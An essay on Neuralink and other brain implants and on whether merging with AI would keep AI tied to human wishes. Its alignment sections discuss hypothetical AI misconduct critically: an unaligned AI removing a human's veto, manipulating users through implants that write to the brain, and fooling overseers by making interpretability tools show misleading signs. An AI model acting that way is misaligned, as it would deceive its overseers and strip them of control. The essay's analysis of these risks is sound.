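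Stimulating the visual cortex produces spots of light called phosphenes. *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026) explains that Neuralink's planned vision implant, Blindsight, would turn a camera's images into patterns of these spots. Another group has already tried this approach in people. In October 2026, Rush University Medical Center in Chicago announced its third successful implantation of a device that the Illinois Institute of Technology had spent almost thirty years developing. Its developers compare the result to looking through the holes of a kitchen colander. According to *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* (Laws, 2026), the device may help with simple tasks, but users can't read or recognise faces with it and still need a cane or guide dog.

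Artificial sight has advanced further in the eye than in the brain. Landymore (2026) reports in *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* that the company Science Corp received approval in July 2026 to sell an eye implant in Europe. An eye implant can leave much of the work to the patient's own optic nerve and brain.

Implants can produce spots of light because the visual cortex is laid out like a map of the field of view, with neighbouring places in one corresponding to neighbouring places in the other, so engineers know roughly where a spot will appear. Nobody has a comparable map for ideas. The thought of a penguin involves many scattered neurons, which also take part in other thoughts, and their arrangement differs from person to person. An electrode excites whatever cells lie near its tip, whether or not they belong to the intended pattern. Implanting a skill would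 be harder still, because a skill depends on the strengths of a vast number of connections between neurons, and no one knows which pulses would set them correctly.

Scientists raised this objection in August 2020, when Neuralink presented Gertrude, a pig with an implant in the part of her brain that served her snout. The audience heard a bleep each time the neurons fired. *Neurologists aren't so sure about Elon Musk's Neuralink brain implant startup* (Morris, 2020) collected the reactions. Graeme Moffat of the University of Toronto saw "order of magnitude leaps", and the Stanford neuroscientist Sergey Stavisky was impressed by the progress since 2019. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex said the recording technology was decades old. Andrew Jackson, a professor of neural interfaces at Newcastle University, thought 1,024 channels were unremarkable but praised the wireless electronics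 and the surgical robot.

Jackson was much more sceptical about Musk's suggestion that people would one day save and replay memories. He called writing to the brain "even more questionable" than reading thoughts, because electrical stimulation cannot meaningfully target specific networks of neurons. Musk replied that academics often overvalue ideas and undervalue "bringing them to fruition".

Neuralink's progress in recording brain activity supports Musk's reply. The company took an old technique, made it wireless and put it into people who use it at home. But the reply doesn't answer Jackson's point about writing to the brain, because nobody yet has an idea for doing so that a company could bring to fruition. In October 2026 the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman still called this the biggest problem in the field, according to AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight*.

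### How many neurons a merger would need

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each of Neuralink's electrodes records roughly one neuron, recording every neuron would require about 84 million times as many electrodes, which is about 26 doublings. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, 26 doublings would take nearly two centuries.

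The pace may have increased. Neuralink showed a device with 1,024 channels in 2020 and has announced one with about 3,000 electrodes. That growth over six years amounts to a doubling about every four, which would cut the wait for whole-brain coverage to roughly a century. Sen and colleagues cite a forecast that neural recordings will reach 10 billion bits per second within the next decade, which could mean 20,000 finely sampled channels or a million coarsely sampled ones. Starting from 1,024 channels, that would be a doubling every 1 to 2.3 years. If such growth continued, it would reach the whole brain in 26 to 61 years.

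Heat would become a problem long before then. At the N1's sampling rate, 86 billion electrodes would produce about 17 million billion bits per second. Sending them at a trillionth of a joule per bit, less energy than nearly all the laboratory radios use, would take 17 kilowatts inside the skull. An implant on that scale would have to discard almost everything it recorded.

Useful implants need far fewer neurons. Sen and colleagues note that recordings from a few hundred are enough for typing, decoding speech or moving a robotic arm. DJ Seo, Neuralink's president, has suggested a different target for merging, based on the 200 to 300 million or so fibres that connect the two halves of the brain, which feel like one mind. In an interview ElonX quotes, he wondered whether a "mind meld" would need a similar number of electrodes. Reaching that number would take about 18 doublings from today, or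 some 125 years at Stevenson and Kording's pace and 70 at Neuralink's own.

Seo's comparison is the better guide to merging, because joining two systems closely doesn't require recording every neuron. But the brain's two halves develop together from before birth, and each learns to use the other's signals. An implant would have to achieve something similar between an adult brain and a machine. The success of small implants also weakens the case for building huge ones, particularly if people form intentions at only about 10 bits per second.

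### Musk's forecasts and what happened

Musk has often given dates for Neuralink's progress. Rev's transcript of his May 2020 conversation with Rogan includes two of them. Basenor's *Neuralink in 2026* (2026) reports his target for the number of implants, and AI Shift News reports his forecast for vision.

| Date | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Symbiosis "probably on the order of a decade" away | Two years left; no Neuralink implant writes to a human brain |
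| May 2020 | First human implant perhaps in less than a year | Happened in January 2024, after three years and eight months |
| May 2020 | No need to talk in five to ten years, with ten more likely | Harrell's implant works at about a third of lecture speed |
| Mid-2024 | More than 1,000 human implants achievable in 2026 | More than 30 |
| June 2025 | First vision implants in six to 12 months | None announced |

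On 3 December 2026 Musk said that the first Blindsight operation would come soon, and *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk* (Delgado, 2026) also reports this promise.

Musk hedged most of these forecasts. He called making speech unnecessary within five years the "best case scenario", and he was right that the first versions would only be medical. The first human implant arrived late, but that delay is a weak guide to how the other forecasts will turn out, because researchers had recorded from human brains for years before Neuralink did. Making speech unnecessary in the way Musk described to Rogan would mean passing a complex idea from one mind to another without putting it into words, and nobody has shown how to do that at any speed.

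### What AI does in the meantime

Musk's argument depends on the implant arriving before AI gets too far ahead. As of late 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can work in large teams, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Implants are only now entering the trials that could lead to their sale as medical devices.

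The two technologies already work together to some extent. In Paradromics' September announcement, Angle called the company's implant a "conduit between human intention and AI" and predicted that users would soon query and control AI models with it more effectively. That would be a great gain for someone who cannot type or speak, but a healthy person can already give an agent the same instructions by keyboard. At 40 words a minute, a Neuralink user needs five minutes to write a 200-word request, and the average typist needs about four. If the agent then works on the request for a day, even an instantaneous link would save at most five minutes.

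## Whether merging would keep AI tied to human wishes

A fast link to an AI would protect people only if the AI kept doing what they wanted. Musk thinks it would, because he sees the same arrangement in the human brain.

### The third layer

Musk describes the brain as having two layers. The limbic system, which he calls the primitive brain, supplies the basic drives, and the cortex plans and understands. The cortex is far cleverer, but according to The Singju Post, Musk told Joe Rogan in 2018 that it is "mostly in service to the limbic system" and spends most of its computing power trying to keep the limbic system happy. Musk also said he had never met anyone who wanted to delete either layer. On this view, an AI could become a third layer, cleverer than the cortex, and serve the other two in the same way. *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) quotes a stronger version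 from 2017, in which Musk said that with tight enough symbiosis the AI would not be "other" because "it would be you".

Musk thinks a slow link would let the AI "de facto" separate from the person. With a fast link, he thinks each AI would reflect its owner's wishes, and together the AIs would produce the "sum of human will".

Musk expected objections to his layered picture of the brain, telling Rogan in 2020 that "the brain purist will argue with this definition", according to Rev. The picture goes back to the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, who in the 1960s described the human brain as a reptile's brain with newer parts on top. Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen attacked it in their 2020 paper *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, explaining that all vertebrates share the same basic brain regions, and that evolution reshaped those regions instead of stacking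 new ones on old. The brain therefore offers no precedent for Musk's argument, which needs an example of a newer, smarter system joining an older, simpler one and then serving it.

Musk could drop his description of the brain as layers and keep his main point, since the parts of the brain that plan do largely pursue aims that emotion and appetite supply. But bandwidth doesn't explain why they do. Rival trading firms exchange enormous amounts of data every second and still compete. The parts of the brain that plan and those that produce emotion and appetite grow from the same genes in the same body, and neither can survive or reproduce without the other. If the cortex didn't respond to hunger, the whole person would die, including the cortex. An AI, by contrast, comes out of a company's training process, runs on hardware elsewhere, and could keep running after its user died.

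An AI could also serve a person's limbic system and still serve the person badly. Musk told Rogan that online networks succeed through "limbic resonance" with their users. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that he had become "extremely addicted to the internet" and had to make a real effort to stop. His feeds satisfied his impulses but served his considered wishes badly. An AI wired to people's drives could do the same with much better information about them.

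### The aligned-or-not dilemma

People who work on alignment mainly object that the implant would not be what made the AI safe. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, by the blogger niplav on the forum LessWrong, gathers the arguments on both sides, which had been scattered across short posts and tweets. niplav claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment and assumes that an advanced AI will try to achieve some goal as fully as it can.

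If that goal already matches what people want, the AI is safe with or without an implant. If it doesn't, a person who can change the AI's plans is an obstacle to the goal, so the AI has a reason to remove that person's influence. An implant that can write to the brain would also give the AI a way to manipulate that person directly. niplav points out that people have long practice resisting manipulation through speech, but the brain has no comparable defence against hostile signals sent directly to its neurons. Engineers could restrict the link to a few bits and a few brain regions, but that would remove much of the reason for having it.

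niplav also calls Musk's comparison with the limbic system "leaky". The two parts of the brain are not rivals in which the cleverer one has goals of its own, whereas an unaligned AI would be exactly that.

The dilemma is a strong argument against Musk's version of merging, but it assumes that the AI's goals are settled before anyone connects to it. Developers shape those goals over months of training, and an interface that gave developers more information about what people want might help them produce an aligned AI in the first place. niplav accepts this but doubts it would help much. Someone at a keyboard can already rate an AI's answers or inspect its workings, so an implant would only make the same supervision faster. If it doubled the supervisor's speed, the advantage would vanish once the AI became twice as fast.

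An AI that does not pursue any goal to the limit might not interfere with a person's veto. But then the veto would work just as well from a keyboard as through a brain implant.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake. He would rather change how developers build AI. Musk would presumably answer that he asked for restraint for years and nobody listened.

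### The slow partner

A human-AI pair is limited by its weaker member, so once the AI passes human ability, the human would hold the pair back even if the AI were willing to cooperate. niplav expects AI systems with no human part to outcompete such pairs, partly because a pair would also have to translate the AI's increasingly strange concepts into human ones.

Suppose a job takes 1,000 steps and an AI needs a hundredth of a second for each, so it finishes in ten seconds. If a person must approve every step and takes one second to decide, the job takes nearly 17 minutes. An implant could save the time it takes to press a key, but the person would still need the second to think. A model ten times as fast would finish alone in one second, but the supervised job would still take nearly 17 minutes. The person could approve only the important steps, but then the AI would do most of the work unsupervised.

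The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already doubted in *Superintelligence* (2014) that implants would let people keep up with AI. He thought surgery carried serious risks and devices outside the body could provide most of the benefits. As niplav notes, that chapter is about whether interfaces could produce superintelligence, and leaves open whether the result would be aligned. It is therefore more relevant to whether people could compete with AI than to the dilemma.

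Musk turned to merging because he thought nobody could stop or regulate AI. If so, nobody can stop competing companies from building AI that is faster because it has no human in it. A government able to ban such AI could also have imposed the rules he gave up on.

### What the defenders propose

Robert Long, a philosopher who works on AI, distinguishes three ways a brain-computer interface might help with alignment. It could make people smarter, including alignment researchers, it could merge people with AI, or it could supply data that directly improves alignment methods. Long calls the third "alignment aid" in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*.

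Developers now train models partly by having people rate the models' answers, but a rating carries very little information. A brain recording might show that the person found an answer funny, or felt uneasy about it without knowing why. Developers could train a model to predict those reactions, or to imitate how people think as well as what they write. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a similar plan, in which researchers would label a large collection of brain recordings with the values and traits they reflect.

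Nobody knows how much this would add. Researchers would first have to learn which brain patterns go with which feelings, and niplav cites work suggesting that the brain may not store values in any one place. Still, this proposal handles the dilemma better than the others because it would take effect while the AI's goals were still forming. It would only need to read from the brain, possibly with sensors outside the skull, and a few thousand volunteers might supply the recordings instead of billions of users. The proposal is therefore a reason to study brains, but it gives most people little reason to merge with AI.

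In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, made the fullest political case for merging. He expects someone will eventually build a superintelligence unless a world government prevents it, and he doesn't think people would trust a world government with that power. He also sees a balance among many competing AIs as seemingly unstable, because the strongest might pull ahead, and even a stable balance could leave people as pets. He therefore wants tools that keep a person involved at every stage of a decision, starting with software in which an artist and an AI revise a picture together. Brain interfaces would later cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. If people took part in each step, they would have less reason to hand high-level planning to an AI, and a badly aligned plan would be less likely to get through.

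That is a better account of how merging might help than Musk has given, because it specifies what the human would do. niplav considers a similar design in which people with implants do the long-term planning and AI handles the short-term work. Both designs still have the problem of the 1,000 approvals, because cutting the delay doesn't reduce the time a person needs to judge a plan.

In *The Merge*, Altman argues that two species that both want to be dominant will fight, so people and AI should become "one team", and that a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". His definition of a merge is loose enough to include becoming close friends with a chatbot, which needs no implant. He thought the process had already begun, citing phones that tell people what to do and social media feeds that determine how they feel. In those examples the machine influences the person, the reverse of what Musk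 promises. TechRadar quotes Altman writing in June 2025 that "the merge happens slowly". The Nation (2026) reports that by May 2026 he was promising tools to "augment and elevate people" rather than entities to replace them.

Altman also co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity. The company launched in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* describes its plan to put proteins into neurons that make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres into the brain, far deeper than Neuralink's threads. That would probably require gene therapy, and no existing therapy could spread widely enough through the brain. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, calls such a device "equally important as AGI [artificial general intelligence] itself" because it would make the technology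 meaningful to people. He does not claim that the device would keep an AI under control.

Musk told Lex Fridman in 2024 that faster communication between humans and AI would improve alignment. That would be true if AI went wrong mainly because it didn't know what people wanted, but faster communication wouldn't fix an AI that knew what they wanted and pursued something else.

A faster link might also carry less of the person's own will than it appears to. Bashkansky left OpenAI in July 2026 to join Conduit, which trains models to turn brain signals into text. She imagines a working morning in 2027 when she wears a headband and glances at some charts for ten seconds each. Conduit's model turns her vague reactions into full written instructions and automatically sends them to an AI agent. Later, as she makes coffee, a passing thought about a lunch appointment leads the agent to update another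 chart. She compares the method to satellite navigation, where a noisy signal becomes useful once software combines it with a map and a route. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI likewise expects AI to "interpret intent" from "limited and noisy signals".

The software in these plans guesses whatever the brain signal leaves out. That could be convenient, but it is a weak safeguard, because a wrong guess that feels like one's own wish is hard to notice. Someone typing an instruction at least has to decide what to ask for.

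### How much time the proposals need

These proposals make very different assumptions about how long AI will take to outgrow human control. Musk's plan is slow. He would consider implants for healthy people only after thousands of patients had used them for years and the risks had proved low, according to Fortune (2024). In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, Shulman (2023) accepts that cleverer people could help with alignment but doubts that the available enhancement methods will achieve much before AGI.

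| Proposal | What has to happen, and when |
|---|---|
| Brain data for training (Long) | Useful recordings while developers are still shaping the AI's goals; existing sensors might be enough |
| Enhancement (Shulman) | Wide use before AGI, which he thinks unlikely |
| Musk's merger | Years of safe medical use, then healthy people, then billions of them |
| Buterin's merger | Fast implants before anyone builds a superintelligence that works without people |
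| Altman's merge | A gradual process, already under way in 2017 |
| Thought-to-text (Bashkansky) | A headband by 2027; by 2035, an AI that feels like another limb |

Bashkansky accepts that society may have to choose how superhuman to make its AIs. *We have to Upgrade*, the post that Shulman was answering, argues that people should stay in control long enough to improve their own minds. On that view, merging comes after the control problem has been solved, at least temporarily, whereas Musk proposed merging as a response to the failure of control.

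### Manipulation, hacking and coercion

Interfaces that write to the brain carry the largest new risks. Musk told Rogan in 2020 that such interfaces might eventually let people replay a memory with every sensation, and also edit it. "You could change what you think was your past", he said. He added that their conversation might be a replayed memory. He put the chance at zero for himself because he had no implant, but said it would be above zero for anyone who had one. Musk was describing a marvel, but if owners can edit their memories without being able to tell afterwards, an intruder can also edit them without the owners knowing.

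Rogan raised that possibility a few minutes later, asking whether something could get into a device that uses Bluetooth. Musk said he had been talking about bad ideas that spread between people, and didn't answer the question.

A read-only implant could not tamper with the brain directly, but it would still help a manipulator. Musk told Axios in 2018 that AI could produce "incredibly effective propaganda" by watching how people react online and improving its message within milliseconds. Brain recordings would show people's reactions more directly than clicks do. niplav adds that an AI could manipulate people who inspect its inner workings by making the inspection tools display something misleading, such as signs that it is suffering. This would also work on people who view the tools' output on a screen rather than through an implant.

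Governments could misuse the same abilities. A state that could read loyalty from people's brains would find opponents before they acted, and a state that could also write to their brains might change their minds. niplav points to a 2020 analysis that treats brain interfaces as a possible route to lasting worldwide totalitarianism. Musk's assurance that the implant is optional would mean little if a country required one for a job or a passport.

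He also told Rogan that a person could "totally take it out". That option is a protection with the coin-sized device. It would be weaker with a full merger, since Musk agreed in the same conversation that full symbiosis would probably mean replacing much of the top of the skull. Someone whose wishes the implant had altered might also not want it removed.

Buterin takes these dangers seriously and wants a security-focused open-source movement, rather than closed companies, to lead the work. Open code would let outsiders look for weaknesses, but it would not stop a government from making people use the technology. He also argues that an AI acting independently of people would be even more dangerous. That may well be true, but it only favours implants if they prevent such an AI.

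### Whether the same person would remain

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that everyone who merged would survive. In *Artificial You* (2019) she examines the idea that a person is a pattern of information, which could in principle move from brain to machine. Enhancement changes the pattern, and the idea gives no clear rule for how much change a person can survive. The pattern could also be copied, and two copies can't both be the original. If chips cannot support consciousness, replacing enough of the brain with them would end a person's experience even if the body kept talking and working.

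Musk told Rogan that people might one day save the state of their brain, like a saved game, and restore it later. The restored person would be a little different, he said, but so is anyone who wakes up in the morning, and "you'd certainly think you're you". But a copy would think so too, even if the original were still alive, so this belief doesn't show that the restored person is the same one. The worry about identity is slight for an implant that leaves the brain as it was. It grows as more of the thinking moves into the machine, as it would with a third layer much cleverer than the cortex.

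### Who would get an implant

Rogan also asked whether the first buyers would get so far ahead that nobody could catch them. Musk said this was "not a super huge concern" because people already differ greatly in ability and resources, and a company such as SpaceX can do far more than any individual.

Musk suggested that buyers could take out a loan, which addresses the price but not Rogan's question about the head start. Early buyers would earn more partly because their competitors had no implant. As implants spread, that advantage would shrink, and later buyers would take on debt for a smaller gain. If AI could do the same work without a human partner, buyers might earn nothing extra to repay the loan with.

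Unequal access also weakens the safety argument, because the "sum of human will" would include only the people who had joined. Their wishes can also conflict. Musk told Rogan in 2018 that the most likely danger on the way to advanced AI was people using it against each other. *We have to Upgrade* similarly warns that awful people would go on doing awful things "with way more leverage". If two enemies each had an AI that faithfully served them, both AIs would be tied to human wishes, and the enemies would be better armed.
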